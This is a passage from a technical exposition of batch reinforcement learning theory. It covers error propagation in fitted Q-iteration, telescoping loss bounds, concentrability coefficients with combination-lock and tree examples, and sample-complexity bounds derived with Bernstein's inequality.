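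A coefficient that covered only the greedy policies of functions in F would fail for a similar reason. The action a' is sometimes greedy for f and sometimes for Q*, so the policy that selects it need not be greedy for any function in F. The proof therefore requires C to cover such policies, even though no learner would output them.

### The version for fitted Q-iteration

FQI controls fₖ − Tfₖ₋₁, so the proof inserts Tfₖ₋₁ where it previously inserted Tf. The other steps stay the same and give

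‖fₖ − Q*‖_ν ≤ √C‖fₖ − Tfₖ₋₁‖_μ + γ‖fₖ₋₁ − Q*‖_ν'.

The last term has the same form as the left-hand side, one round earlier and one time step later. Write εⱼ for the regression error ‖fⱼ − Tfⱼ₋₁‖_μ of round j. Applying the inequality k times gives

‖fₖ − Q*‖_ν ≤ √C(εₖ + γεₖ₋₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹ε₁) + γᵏVmax.

If no round has a regression error above ε, the sum in brackets is at most ε/(1−γ). The first half of the earlier proof applies to fₖ unchanged, so

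v* − v^π_fₖ ≤ 2√C·ε/(1−γ)² + 2γᵏVmax/(1−γ).

The term with γᵏ accounts for stopping after k rounds, and it equals the classical bound for exact value iteration that Ernst and colleagues quote. The sum gives more weight to errors in later rounds. With γ = 0.9, an error made 44 rounds before the end has less than 1% of the weight of an equal error in the last round, so a rough fit in the early rounds does little harm.

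### The telescoping bound

The proofs above compare f with Q*. *Q\* Approximation Schemes for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Xie and Jiang, 2020) instead compares the return that f predicts for a policy with the policy's actual return, which saves a factor of 1/(1−γ).

Their bound uses the discounted occupancy of a policy, which is the average of its state-action distributions over time, with weights that decline by a factor of γ per step:

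d^π(s, a) = (1−γ) Σ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

The factor 1−γ makes the probabilities sum to one. Now follow π along a trajectory and add up the discounted differences between the score of each pair and the discounted score of the next:

Σ γᵗ[f(sₜ, aₜ) − γf(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁)] = f(s₀, a₀).

Every score after the first occurs twice, with opposite signs, and the sum collapses like a telescope. Subtracting the discounted rewards from both sides and taking expectations gives

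E[f(s₀, a₀)] − v^π = 1/(1−γ) · E[f(s, a) − r − γf(s', a')],

where (s, a) on the right has distribution d^π and a' is the action of π at s'. The left-hand side is the amount by which f overestimates the policy's return. The equation is exact for every f and every π.

To bound the loss, Xie and Jiang split it into three differences. Write f(π) for the expected score of the first action when π chooses it, with s₀ ∼ ρ:

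v* − v^π_f = [v* − f(π*)] + [f(π*) − f(π_f)] + [f(π_f) − v^π_f].

The middle bracket is never positive, because π_f picks the highest score in every state. The first bracket is the amount by which f underestimates the optimal policy. The telescoping identity turns it into a mean of r + γf(s', π*(s')) − f(s, a), and replacing the score of π*'s action at s' by the maximum can only increase this, which leaves Tf − f. For the last bracket no such step is necessary, since π_f already takes the maximising action. With d* for the occupancy of π* and d_f for that of π_f, the result is

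v* − v^π_f ≤ 1/(1−γ) · (E_d*[Tf − f] + E_d_f[f − Tf]).

So f can do harm by being lower than its Bellman update where the optimal policy goes, or higher than its Bellman update where the learned policy goes. Errors in the other direction reduce the bound, and errors of opposite sign under the same occupancy cancel because the expectations contain no absolute values. Xie and Jiang mention a cruder maximum-norm version by Williams and Baird (1993), which lacks this property.

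Squared-loss methods control only the size of the error under μ, so their analysis has to give up the cancellation. An occupancy is a weighted average of admissible distributions, and therefore also at most C times μ at every pair. Each of the two means is at most the norm of f − Tf under its occupancy, hence at most √C‖f − Tf‖_μ, and

v* − v^π_f ≤ 2√C/(1−γ) · ‖f − Tf‖_μ.

The argument uses C for only two distributions, d* and d_f. Jiang and Xie consider it natural that the data must cover d*, since nobody can learn a near-optimal policy from data that lack information about it. Covering d_f is more troublesome because the learned policy depends on the random dataset, so an assumption fixed in advance must cover the greedy policy of every function in F. This is still weaker than the earlier requirement, which also included policies that switch between the choices of f and Q*. Pessimistic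 methods can avoid having to cover every greedy policy by keeping f low enough that only the d* term matters.

### Comparing the bounds

Let C = 42 and let the Bellman error ‖f − Tf‖_μ be 0.001·Vmax. The square root of 42 is about 6.5, which gives these upper limits on the loss:

| Bound | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Through the distance to Q*: 2√C/(1−γ)² | 1.3·Vmax | 130·Vmax |
| Telescoping: 2√C/(1−γ) | 0.13·Vmax | 1.3·Vmax |

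Every policy's loss is at most Vmax, so the bound through Q* is uninformative at γ = 0.9, whereas the telescoping bound limits the loss to 13% of Vmax. At γ = 0.99, neither bound is informative. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1·Vmax at this discount factor requires a Bellman error below about 0.00008·Vmax with the telescoping bound, and one a hundred times smaller with the bound through Q*.

A small example shows where the extra factor comes from. In a start state, an agent chooses once between a state "low", which gives no reward forever, and a state "high", which gives a reward of 0.02 at every step. The choice itself gives no reward. With γ = 0.9, the true values of low and high are 0 and 0.2. Suppose f gives both states the value 0.1, and gives both actions in the start state the discounted value 0.09. The Bellman error f − Tf is then 0.01 at low, −0.01 at high and zero at the start.

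The two actions tie, so the greedy policy may choose low, at a loss of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. In the telescoping bound, the underestimate at high and the overestimate at low each contribute 0.01 × (0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 0.09, so their total equals the loss.

The argument through Q*, in its maximum-norm form, gives a bound of 2 instead. In the example, f does differ from Q* by up to 0.1, and an error of this size can reduce the value by 0.2 in one decision. The bound is 2 because it allows for this loss at every time step, although the agent decides only once.

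### Why fitted Q-iteration keeps the quadratic factor

The minimax method gets this saving because it targets f − Tf directly. FQI does not, because its last iterate can have a Bellman error much larger than its regression error. Xie and Jiang show this with a process like the earlier two-state example, in which u leads to v without reward. Suppose F is now a full table and all the data come from u. In each round FQI sets fₖ(u) = γfₖ₋₁(v), but the data do not determine fₖ(v). If fₖ(v) alternates between 0 and Vmax, every regression fits perfectly, yet the absolute Bellman error at u is γVmax in every round. The minimax method always returns a function with f(u) = γf(v), which has zero Bellman error under μ.

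C is infinite in this example, so the bounds apply to neither method. When the data do cover all policies, FQI reaches a small Bellman error by approaching Q*. In the maximum norm, if each round's error is at most ε, fₖ eventually stays within about ε/(1−γ) of Q*, and the Bellman error of fₖ is at most 1 + γ times its distance from Q*. For γ = 0.9, this allows a Bellman error 19 times the regression error of a single round. Substituting this Bellman error into the telescoping bound brings back the factor 1/(1−γ)².

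Xie and Jiang cite a result by Scherrer and Lesner (2012) that the quadratic dependence on 1/(1−γ) is tight for approximate value iteration, the general scheme to which FQI belongs, so a better proof would not remove it. The dependence becomes linear in two cases. If FQI happens to converge, its fixed point is also a minimax solution with G = F, and the telescoping bound applies in full. Scherrer and Lesner also obtain a linear dependence by cycling through the greedy policies of many successive iterates instead of using only the last policy. This takes on the order of 1/(1−γ) policies, about 100 for γ = 0.99, and Xie and Jiang suspect that this complexity is why practitioners have not adopted the idea.

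## Concentrability coefficients: definitions, size and necessity

The bounds that start from a μ-weighted error all contain √C, where C is the largest ratio between an admissible distribution and μ. If C rises from 42 to 21,000,000, the Bellman error has to be about 700 times smaller for the same guarantee. Both values occur below, in the same 21-state problem with different data. In other problems C is very large whatever the data. Much of the literature therefore uses related coefficients that are smaller or easier to check.

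### One step, m steps and a discounted average

The simplest of these coefficients limits a single transition. Munos and Szepesvári take μ to be a distribution over states and let C_μ be the smallest number with

P(s' | s, a) ≤ C_μ·μ(s') for all s, a and s'.

C_μ is small when transitions are noisy. If every action leads to a uniformly random state and μ is uniform, C_μ is 1. A deterministic transition puts all its probability on one state, so with N states and uniform μ, C_μ equals N. In a continuous space, where densities replace probabilities, a deterministic transition makes C_μ infinite. Requiring a finite C_μ there rules out systems that are even partly deterministic, which Munos and Szepesvári think may matter in finance.

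To include such systems, they look at where the system can be after m steps:

c(m) = the largest value of Pr(s_m = s)/μ(s) over all states s and all policies, with s₀ ∼ ρ.

The policy may change from step to step. A weighted average then combines the values for different m:

C_ρ,μ = (1−γ)² Σ mγ^(m−1) c(m), summed over m = 1, 2, 3, …

The weights (1−γ)²mγ^(m−1) add up to one. The factor m comes from how errors contribute to the loss, which Munos (2007) works out state by state in *Performance Bounds in Lp norm for Approximate Value Iteration*. The agent follows the learned policy for j steps, and the error at the state it reaches goes back through m − j rounds of value iteration, each looking one step further ahead. Each combination is discounted by γ^m, and there are m of them, from j = 0 to j = m − 1.

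C_ρ,μ is never larger than C_μ. To prove this, let ν be any distribution of the state at time m − 1 and let π be the policy for the next step. Then

Pr(s_m = s') = Σ ν(s)P(s' | s, π(s)) ≤ Σ ν(s)·C_μ·μ(s') = C_μ·μ(s'),

where the sums run over s. So c(m) ≤ C_μ for every m ≥ 1, and an average of numbers that are at most C_μ is itself at most C_μ.

C_μ can be much larger than the averaged coefficient. In Munos's chain walk example, a row of N states with deterministic moves, C_μ equals N, while the averaged coefficient can be small and independent of N. Suppose each action moves the agent at most one place and both ρ and μ are uniform. After m steps, the probability at any state can only have come from the 2m + 1 states within distance m, each of which started with probability 1/N. That probability is therefore at most (2m + 1)/N, so c(m) ≤ 2m + 1. For γ = 0.9, the averaged coefficient is then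 at most 39 for any N.

The plain coefficient C is defined over state-action pairs. If μ picks actions uniformly, C is |A| times the largest c(m) over m ≥ 0, because a policy can put all its probability on one action in the last state. C does not discount later steps, so it is large even if c(m) becomes large only after many steps.

C_μ remains useful because it does not involve ρ. Munos and Szepesvári use it to bound the loss from every start state, although their algorithm controls only a weighted average of the regression errors. *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability* (2020) also needs a stronger coefficient than usual. Its algorithm groups states, and its errors propagate through the grouped model's transitions, which can produce distributions that no policy produces in the real MDP. A one-step bound still holds after grouping, because a mixture of transitions that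 each satisfy the bound also satisfies it.

*Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes* (2014) defines two of the weaker coefficients in the family. The first is an average of c(m) with weights (1−γ)γ^m, which matches the discounted occupancies in the telescoping bound. The second, C_π*, compares μ only with the occupancy of an optimal policy. C_π* is at most the first coefficient, because c(m) is a maximum over policies that include the optimal one. Pessimistic methods need only a coefficient like C_π*.

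### Growth of c(m) as a stability condition

Whether C_ρ,μ is finite depends on how quickly c(m) grows compared with the discounting. If c(m) = m, the sum has a closed form:

C_ρ,μ = (1−γ)² Σ m²γ^(m−1) = (1+γ)/(1−γ),

which is 19 for γ = 0.9. If c(m) = 2^m, the terms grow like m·1.8^m and the sum is infinite.

The coefficients c(m) can grow exponentially even in a simple system. Let the state be a number between 0 and 1 that halves at every step, and let ρ and μ be uniform. After m steps the state lies between 0 and 2^(−m), where its density is 2^m, so c(m) = 2^m. With γ = 0.4, discounting outweighs this growth and C_ρ,μ is 18.

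Munos and Szepesvári connect the growth rate to the top Lyapunov exponent, which dynamical systems theory uses to measure how quickly a sequence of vectors grows under repeated multiplication by matrices. A positive exponent indicates an unstable system, one that is sensitive to its initial conditions. In the version for MDPs, the vector is the distribution of states, and the policies are those that make its largest ratio to μ grow fastest:

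Λ = lim sup of (1/m)·ln c(m) as m → ∞.

C_ρ,μ is finite if Λ < ln(1/γ). For γ = 0.9 the threshold is about 0.105, or growth of about 11% per step. Antos and colleagues give the stricter condition Λ ≤ 0, which suffices for every discount factor. Both papers interpret a finite C_ρ,μ as a form of stability.

This stability is a property of the density and can differ from the stability of individual trajectories. The halving system is stable in the engineering sense, since all its trajectories are pulled towards zero, yet its Λ is ln 2. The ability to concentrate probability drives c(m) up. An agent with precise control can steer many start states into one small region where the data may be thin. Noise prevents this, and Antos and colleagues therefore describe their assumption as one of controllability, "or rather uncontrollability".

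In a finite MDP, c(m) is at most one over the smallest probability under μ. C_ρ,μ is therefore finite whenever μ covers every state, and only its size is informative.

### Averaging the density ratio

All the coefficients so far depend on the single state where the ratio to μ is largest. Farahmand, Munos and Szepesvári (2010), in *Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration*, replace this maximum by a root mean square. Let ν be the distribution after some number of steps and w = ν/μ its ratio to the data distribution. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, any error g satisfies

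E_ν|g| = E_μ[w|g|] ≤ √(E_μ[w²])·‖g‖_μ.

The new factor is never larger than the old one, because E_μ[w²] = E_ν[w], and a mean of w is at most its maximum. It is much smaller when the ratio is large only on a set with low probability under ν. Suppose a set has probability one in a million under μ and one in a thousand under ν, and the ratio is constant on the set and constant outside it. The maximum ratio is 1,000, so the old factor is √1,000 ≈ 32. The mean of w² under μ is about 2, so the new factor is about 1.4.

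Farahmand and colleagues illustrate the difference with a chain of 1,000 states and a single policy that drifts towards state 1. The start state is drawn uniformly from states 400 to 600, and μ is uniform on the whole chain. The maximum ratio starts at about 5 and rises as the distribution concentrates around state 1, while the averaged version rises far less. On a chain of N states where all the probability ends up in state 1, the maximum ratio tends to N and the averaged version to √N.

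Their conclusion that the loss bound then grows with N^(1/4) instead of N^(1/2) overstates the gain. Suppose the error is e at state 1 and zero elsewhere. Its μ-weighted norm is e/√N and its mean under the final distribution is e, so any valid factor for bounding the mean by the norm must be at least √N. The older argument gives the same factor because it takes the square root of the maximum ratio, N. The averaged ratio is √N, but it enters the mean-loss bound without a square root. The refinement helps when a policy seldom visits small, badly covered regions, but not when it goes straight to one.

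### A combination lock

A combination lock shows how strongly C can depend on the data. The agent starts in state 1 of 20. In each state, one of two actions leads to the next state and the other to a sink, which the agent never leaves. Only the correct action in state 20 pays a reward, and the agent then enters the sink too. Including the sink, there are 21 states and 42 state-action pairs.

A policy built from the combination can reach any chosen pair with certainty. If μ is uniform, each pair has probability 1/42, so C is 42.

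Suppose the data come from a policy that picks actions at random, and each data point is a random time step from a run of 20 steps. The policy gets the whole combination right with probability 2^(−20), and the last step makes up one twentieth of the data. The final correct pair, which gives the only reward in the problem, therefore has probability 2^(−20)/20 under μ, and C is 20 × 2^20, about 21 million.

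The table gives the values for both datasets and, for comparison, for a chain of a million states with two deterministic actions and uniform ρ and μ. The discount factor is 0.9.

| Coefficient | Lock, uniform data | Lock, random-policy data | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 42 | 21 million | 2 million |
| C_μ | 21 | 10 million | 1 million |
| C_ρ,μ | 21 | 630,000 | at most 39 |

Discounting nearly removes the problem on the chain, because concentrating probability there takes many steps. It helps much less in the lock, where the agent needs only 19 moves to reach the state that the data almost never contain. At γ = 0.9, a reward 19 steps away still has 14% of its value.

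### The smallest possible C

How small could C be if someone could choose μ freely? Write p(s, a) for the highest probability that any policy can give the pair (s, a) at a single time step. By the definition of C, C·μ(s, a) is at least p(s, a) for every pair. Since μ sums to one, adding up over all pairs gives

C ≥ Σ p(s, a).

A distribution μ proportional to p attains this value. In the lock every p(s, a) is 1, so 42 is the best possible C.

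In a complete binary tree of depth 20, for each of the 2^20 leaves there is a policy that reaches it with certainty, so C is at least 2^20, about a million, for every data distribution. The lock also has 2^20 sequences of 20 actions, but they visit only 21 states in total, whereas each sequence in the tree ends at a different leaf.

### Chen and Jiang's lower bound

A batch learner can easily fail if its data leave out important states. Chen and Jiang regard this failure as trivial, and in their Theorem 4 they use the tree to show that even the best possible data would not be enough.

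The construction uses a complete tree with |A| branches at each node and depth H, where H is 1/(1−γ) rounded down. For two actions and γ = 0.95, this is a binary tree of depth 20. Only leaves give rewards. An ordinary leaf gives 1 or 0 with equal probability, and one special leaf gives 1 with probability 1/2 + ε. Each position of the special leaf defines a different MDP, so there are |A|^H MDPs. Discounting reduces the reward at a leaf only by a constant factor of roughly e, so a policy that misses the special leaf loses a constant fraction of ε.

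The conditions of the theorem favour the learner in every respect except the dynamics:

- Realizability holds. F consists of the optimal Q-functions of all the MDPs in the family, one of which must be the true Q*. Its logarithmic size is H·ln|A|, or about 14 for the binary tree.
- Completeness holds. The auxiliary class G contains the Bellman update of every function in F under every MDP in the family. Its logarithmic size is at most 2H·ln|A|, or about 28.
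- The learner knows the transitions, which are deterministic and the same in every MDP of the family.
- The learner may choose any data distribution.

F and G reveal only that the MDP belongs to the family, which leaves the learner to search for the best leaf. This is the problem of finding the best of |A|^H slot machines, and the number of samples it requires is of order

|A|^H·ln(1/δ)/ε².

The requirement holds even for a learner that explores, choosing each new leaf based on earlier rewards. A batch learner cannot do better, because an explorer that knows the transitions can draw pairs from any μ and run the batch algorithm on them. With 2^20 leaves and ε = 0.1, the requirement is on the order of 100 million samples. No polynomial in |A|, 1/(1−γ), ln|F|, ln|G|, 1/ε and 1/δ can bound the number of samples required for all such trees.

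This is consistent with the upper bounds for FQI and the minimax method, because they also contain C, which is at least |A|^H in the tree.

The theorem proves that realizability, completeness and well-chosen data are not enough for a guarantee that holds for all MDPs. A further restriction is necessary, such as a bound on C. Because the learner could choose μ, this restriction must concern more than the quality of the dataset. Chen and Jiang conclude that concentrability is perhaps more an assumption about the environment than about the data.

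A problem with a large C can still be easy, so the restriction need not take the form of a small C. Suppose the learner in the binary tree knows that the special leaf is either the leftmost or the rightmost. Every data distribution still has C ≥ 2^20, but the learner can sample just these two leaves and compare their averages, which takes on the order of 1/ε² samples. The tree is hard when F allows any leaf to be the special one, and C does not capture this difference because it does not depend on F.

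The theorem also does not rule out learning from data that favour the optimal path. The learner has to fix μ without knowing where the special leaf is. A dataset from an expert who knows its location could contain that leaf many times, making C_π* small while C remains above a million.

### Many observations, few hidden states

Large state spaces do not always resemble the tree. Chen and Jiang consider problems in which the agent receives complex observations, such as camera images, that come from a small set Z of hidden states. For example, a robot in a grid of 100 cells might see a fresh random image of its cell at every step. The number of possible images may be enormous, but the robot's movements depend only on the cell. Chen and Jiang assume that the current image contains all the information relevant to the future, so the images are the states of an MDP.

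For such problems there is always a data distribution with

C ≤ |Z|·|A|.

With 100 cells and four actions, C is at most 400, regardless of the number of images.

This bound follows from the formula for the smallest possible C. A policy can influence how likely each hidden state z is, but not the probability P(s | z) of an image s given z. So no policy can give the image s a probability above the sum of P(s | z) over z. Summed over all images, these maximum probabilities total at most |Z|, and the choice of action contributes the factor |A|.

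Chen and Jiang prove something more practical, namely that a mixture of distributions that policies really produce is enough. Each admissible distribution over images is a weighted sum of the |Z| distributions P(· | z), so all of them lie in a space of at most |Z| dimensions. The proof goes as follows:

1. Represent each admissible distribution by a vector with r ≤ |Z| coordinates, where r is the dimension of the space.
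2. Among all sets of r such vectors, choose one that spans the largest volume.
3. Write any other admissible distribution ν as a combination of the chosen ones, ν₁ to ν_r. No coefficient can exceed 1 in absolute value, because exchanging the corresponding vector for that of ν would then increase the volume.
4. It follows that ν(s) ≤ ν₁(s) + … + ν_r(s) for every image s.
5. Let μ draw the image from the average of ν₁ to ν_r and the action uniformly. The sum in step 4 is r times this average, and the uniform action adds a factor of |A|, so C ≤ r|A| ≤ |Z|·|A|.

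Jiang and Xie apply the same idea to low-rank MDPs, where P(s' | s, a) is the inner product of a d-dimensional vector for (s, a) and another for s'. The best C is then at most d|A|.

These results establish that good data exist, but not that a given log is good or which policies would generate good data. If each state of the combination lock shows the agent a random image, a suitable μ still has C ≤ 42, but random actions still produce data with C of at least 21 million.

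### Coefficients that depend on the function class

A large density ratio is harmless if no relevant error can hide behind it. Chen and Jiang observe that their proofs use C only to convert the norms of particular functions. For the minimax method it is enough that

‖f − Tf‖_ν ≤ √C·‖f − Tf‖_μ for every f in F and every admissible ν.

FQI compares each function with the update of another, so its proof requires more:

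‖f − Tf'‖_ν ≤ √C·‖f − Tf'‖_μ for all f and f' in F and every admissible ν.

One can define C as the smallest number that satisfies the relevant inequality, and the sample complexity bounds still hold.

Under the weaker condition, the minimax coefficient falls to 1 in the tree with two possible special leaves. Suppose the leftmost leaf is special and half the data come from each of the two leaves. The correct candidate has no Bellman error. The wrong one has an error of size ε at each of the two leaves and none elsewhere, so the norm of its error is ε under the data distribution μ and at most ε under any other distribution. The FQI coefficient is infinite for the same data. The difference between the correct candidate and the update of the wrong one is zero at both leaves, where the update contains the true rewards, but nonzero on the branches above, which the data do not cover. Chen and Jiang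 could not adapt their analysis of FQI to the weaker condition, and they leave open whether the obstacle lies in the proof or in the algorithm.

One example is a class of functions that are constant on groups of states, where the grouping is a bisimulation. If the data is spread evenly over the groups, C is at most the number of group-action pairs, even if some individual states never occur in the data.

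Jiang and Xie's survey defines coverage separately for each policy π. It starts from C_π, the largest ratio between the discounted occupancy d^π and μ, and then tightens it using F. Let T^π be the Bellman operator that follows π at the next state instead of taking the maximum, and let g = f − T^π f be the resulting Bellman error. The refined coefficients are

C_π^sq = max over f in F of E_d^π[g²]/E_μ[g²],

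C_π^avg = max over f in F of (E_d^π[g])²/E_μ[g²].

C_π^avg is the smaller of the two because the square of a mean is at most the mean of the squares. It is enough for estimating the return of π, since the telescoping identity involves only the mean of g. If g could be any function, C_π^avg would equal E_μ[(d^π/μ)²], which is the square of Farahmand and colleagues' averaged ratio, applied to the occupancy d^π.

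Suppose, for example, that every g is constant on each of two groups of states, and ignore actions. The groups make up 90% and 10% of the data, and π visits them equally often. Then C_π^sq is at most 0.5/0.1 = 5, and C_π^avg is at most 0.5²/0.9 + 0.5²/0.1 ≈ 2.8. These bounds hold even if π visits individual states that are missing from the data, in which case C_π is infinite. When the functions are linear in a feature vector φ(s, a), C_π^sq is finite if the data cover every feature direction that π uses. C_π^avg is finite if the data cover just the direction of the average feature vector under π.

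Estimating the return of one policy requires coverage of only that policy. Choosing the best policy from a set by comparing such estimates requires coverage of every policy in the set. Jiang and Xie call this all-policy coverage and measure it by the largest C_π. The learner generally cannot compute C_π from its dataset, because d^π depends on the unknown transition probabilities.

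## How many i.i.d. samples are enough

The concentrability coefficient converts an error under μ into a bound on the loss, and that error depends on the number of samples n. Each regression minimises an average over the dataset, but the bounds concern the expectation under μ. Chen and Jiang bound the difference with Bernstein's inequality, which is tighter than Hoeffding's when the variables have small variance.

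### Bounding the regression error

Fix a function f in F, which supplies the target y_f = r + γV_f(s'), and a candidate g in the regression class G. For FQI, G is F itself. Assume completeness, so that G also contains Tf. For a single data point, let X be the squared loss of g minus that of Tf:

X = (g(s, a) − y_f)² − ((Tf)(s, a) − y_f)².

The variance of the target cancels, as in the minimax loss, which leaves

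E[X] = ‖g − Tf‖²_μ.

The expectation of X is therefore exactly the squared error that the proof has to bound. For the variance, factor the difference of squares:

X = (g(s, a) − (Tf)(s, a)) · (g(s, a) + (Tf)(s, a) − 2y_f).

The values of g, Tf and y_f all lie between 0 and Vmax, so the last factor is at most 2Vmax in absolute value. Hence

Var[X] ≤ E[X²] ≤ 4Vmax²‖g − Tf‖²_μ = 4Vmax²·E[X].

The difference between a candidate's loss and Tf's loss has small variance whenever its mean is small, because a candidate close to Tf has nearly the same loss as Tf on every data point, even where the next state was unusual.

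Let X̄ be the average of X over the dataset. For independent data points and one fixed pair (f, g), Bernstein's inequality states that, with probability at least 1−δ',

E[X] − X̄ ≤ √(2Var[X]·ln(1/δ')/n) + 4Vmax²·ln(1/δ')/(3n).

A union bound, which splits the failure probability equally among the |F||G| pairs as in the first section, makes the inequality hold for all of them at once with probability at least 1−δ. With the abbreviation

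u = Vmax²·ln(|F||G|/δ)/n

and the bound on the variance, it becomes

E[X] ≤ X̄ + √(8u·E[X]) + 4u/3.

Now let g be the least-squares fit to the targets y_f. Its average loss on the data is no higher than that of any other function in G, including Tf, so X̄ ≤ 0. This leaves a quadratic inequality in √E[X], with the solution √E[X] ≤ 3.24√u, or

‖g − Tf‖²_μ ≤ 10.5·Vmax²·ln(|F||G|/δ)/n.

Chen and Jiang have 56/3 ≈ 18.7 in place of 10.5, because their variance bound also allows for approximate completeness.

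The argument uses independence to apply Bernstein's inequality. With dependent data, the bound would need a smaller effective sample size in place of n. Completeness guarantees that X̄ ≤ 0 and bounds the variance of X in terms of its mean. If Tf were outside G, the natural comparison would be with the best approximation to Tf in G. Another function in G could then have almost the same expected loss as that approximation and still be far from it, so X could have a small mean and a large variance.

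### Using one batch for every round

In round k of FQI, the targets come from fₖ₋₁, which the algorithm computed from the same dataset. The n values of X for this function are not independent, so Bernstein's inequality does not apply to them directly. The union bound solves this because its inequality holds for every f in F, including whichever function the previous round returned. The same event of probability 1−δ therefore covers all rounds, and the number of rounds does not appear in the bound. Covering every possible fₖ₋₁ puts |F|² instead of |F| in the logarithm, which at most doubles it.

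The alternative is to use fresh data in each round, as Yang and colleagues (2019), cited by Chen and Jiang, do in an analysis of neural networks. This makes the targets independent but uses far more data. For the 73 rounds in the first section's example, with a class of a million functions and δ = 0.05, separate batches need about 50 times as many samples in total as one shared batch for the same guarantee.

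### Fast and slow rates

Hoeffding's inequality ignores the variance, so even for candidates very close to Tf it bounds the gap between E[X] and X̄ only to the order of Vmax²·√(ln(|F||G|/δ)/n). The resulting bound on the squared error falls like n^(−1/2), so the bound on the norm ‖g − Tf‖_μ falls like n^(−1/4). With Bernstein's inequality, the bound on the norm falls like n^(−1/2). Halving this bound takes 16 times as many samples with Hoeffding's inequality and four times as many with Bernstein's.

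Similar fast rates were already known for FQI, but Chen and Jiang know of no earlier proof for the minimax method. The closely related bounds from 2008 have the slow rate even when the function class fits perfectly.

### The sample complexity of fitted Q-iteration

Every round now has a regression error of at most √(56u/3), with G = F. Error propagation multiplies this by 2√C/(1−γ)², and the term for stopping early vanishes as the number of rounds grows. The loss is at most ε·Vmax if

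n ≥ (224/3) · C·ln(|F|²/δ)/(ε²(1−γ)⁴).

Up to the constant, this is Theorem 2 of Chen and Jiang:

n = O(C·ln(|F|/δ)/(ε²(1−γ)⁴)).

Because the error falls as 1/√n, the required n grows with the square of each factor in the loss bound, so √C becomes C and 1/(1−γ)² becomes 1/(1−γ)⁴. The slow rate would square these factors again, and the sample size would then grow with C²/(ε⁴(1−γ)⁸).

### The sample complexity of the minimax method

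The minimax method chooses f and the auxiliary function h together, so its proof needs an extra argument. When realizability and completeness hold exactly, Chen and Jiang's proof can be shortened to four steps. Let f̂ be the function the method returns.

1. Realizability puts Q* in F, so the objective at f̂ is no higher than the objective at Q*.
2. Completeness puts Tf̂ in G, so the objective at f̂ is at least L_D(f̂; f̂) − L_D(Tf̂; f̂). This is the average X̄ for the pair f = g = f̂.
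3. The objective at Q* can exceed zero only because some h in G fits the noise in the targets better than Q* does. By Bernstein's inequality, X̄ is at least E[X] − √(8u·E[X]) − 4u/3 for every such h, and this expression is never below −10u/3. The objective at Q* is therefore at most 10u/3.
4. Together these give X̄ ≤ 10u/3 for f̂, and solving the quadratic again gives ‖f̂ − Tf̂‖²_μ ≤ 16u.

The union bound must also include the pairs with g = f, which hardly changes the logarithm. Chen and Jiang then use the bound through the distance to Q* and obtain Theorem 3:

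n = O(C·ln(|F||G|/δ)/(ε²(1−γ)⁴)).

The telescoping bound improves this result without any change to the statistical step. It has a factor of 1/(1−γ) in the loss instead of 1/(1−γ)², so (1−γ)⁴ becomes (1−γ)²:

n = O(C·ln(|F||G|/δ)/(ε²(1−γ)²)).

At γ = 0.99, this is a 10,000-fold reduction. The reduction does not apply to FQI, because FQI's regression error is not the Bellman error of its last iterate.

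These formulas measure the loss as a fraction of Vmax. For a fixed absolute loss η and rewards of at most 1, ε equals η(1−γ), which gives the sample size two more factors of 1/(1−γ). It grows as 1/(1−γ)⁶ for FQI and 1/(1−γ)⁴ for the minimax method. The first section's lower bound for the tabular case is also for absolute loss and grows as 1/(1−γ)³.

### A numerical example

In this example, C = 42, as in the combination lock with uniform data, and the classes F and G each contain 10⁶ functions. The other parameters are δ = 0.05, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9.

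| Guarantee | Formula without constants | With constants |
|---|---|---|
| FQI | 7 × 10⁸ | 10¹¹ |
| Minimax, through the distance to Q* | 1.3 × 10⁹ | 8 × 10¹⁰ |
| Minimax, telescoping | 1.3 × 10⁷ | 8 × 10⁸ |

For FQI, the constant 224/3 multiplies the number of samples by about 75, and the |F|² in the logarithm nearly doubles it again. At one transition per second, collecting 10¹¹ samples would take about 3,000 years. With the slow rate, the formula would give 3 × 10¹⁶ samples even without constants.

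The lock can be solved with far fewer samples than this. Its transitions and rewards are deterministic, so a learner can reconstruct the whole problem in a table once it has seen all 42 pairs, and 283 uniform draws include every pair with probability at least 95%. Every policy meets the target ε = 0.1 without any data, because the only reward is 19 steps from the start, where discounting reduces it to 1.35% of Vmax.

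The bound is so much larger because it has to hold for every MDP with C = 42 and every complete class of a million functions, and because the proof assumes the worst case at every step simultaneously. The bound is therefore useless for planning how much data to collect.

These upper bounds are more useful for comparisons. Squaring the size of the class, from 10⁶ to 10¹² functions, raises the FQI requirement by only 90%. Replacing the uniform data with data from random actions raises C to 21 million and multiplies n by 500,000. Good coverage therefore reduces the requirement far more here than a small class does. But because these are upper bounds, a larger value for one method does not prove that it needs more data on a particular problem.

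### Approximate completeness

Suppose now that F is only approximately complete, and let b be its inherent Bellman error in the squared norm. The proof compares g with the best approximation to Tf in F. The variance bound becomes 8Vmax²(E[X] + 2b), so some variance remains even when E[X] is zero. With G = F in the definition of u, the steps in Chen and Jiang's proof of Theorem 11 give

loss ≤ 2√C/(1−γ)² · (√(56u/3) + (32ub)^(1/4) + √b) + 2γᵏVmax/(1−γ).

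The term √(56u/3) is the sampling error at the fast rate, and √b is the approximation error, which no amount of data removes. The term between them falls only like n^(−1/4), because u is proportional to 1/n. It looks like a return to the slow rate, but apart from a constant it is the geometric mean of the other two:

(ub)^(1/4) = √(√u · √b).

The mixed term is the geometric mean of the sampling error and the approximation error, so it is never larger than the larger of the two. While the sampling error is larger, the mixed term is at most the sampling error. Once the approximation error is larger, the bound is already close to its floor. If b is zero, the mixed term disappears.

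The published theorem has C^(1/4) in front of the mixed term, but the steps of the proof give √C. The mixed term is a geometric mean of the neighbouring terms only with √C.

Even if the class misses Tf by at most 0.01% of Vmax in the μ-weighted norm, the approximation error contributes 0.13·Vmax to the bound, with the other numbers as in the example. The bound therefore cannot guarantee a loss of 0.1·Vmax or less at any sample size. Beyond about 6 × 10¹⁰ samples, the approximation error exceeds the sampling error.

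The minimax version has one term that depends on the smallest Bellman error of any function in F and another that depends on how well G approximates the functions Tf.

### Infinite function classes

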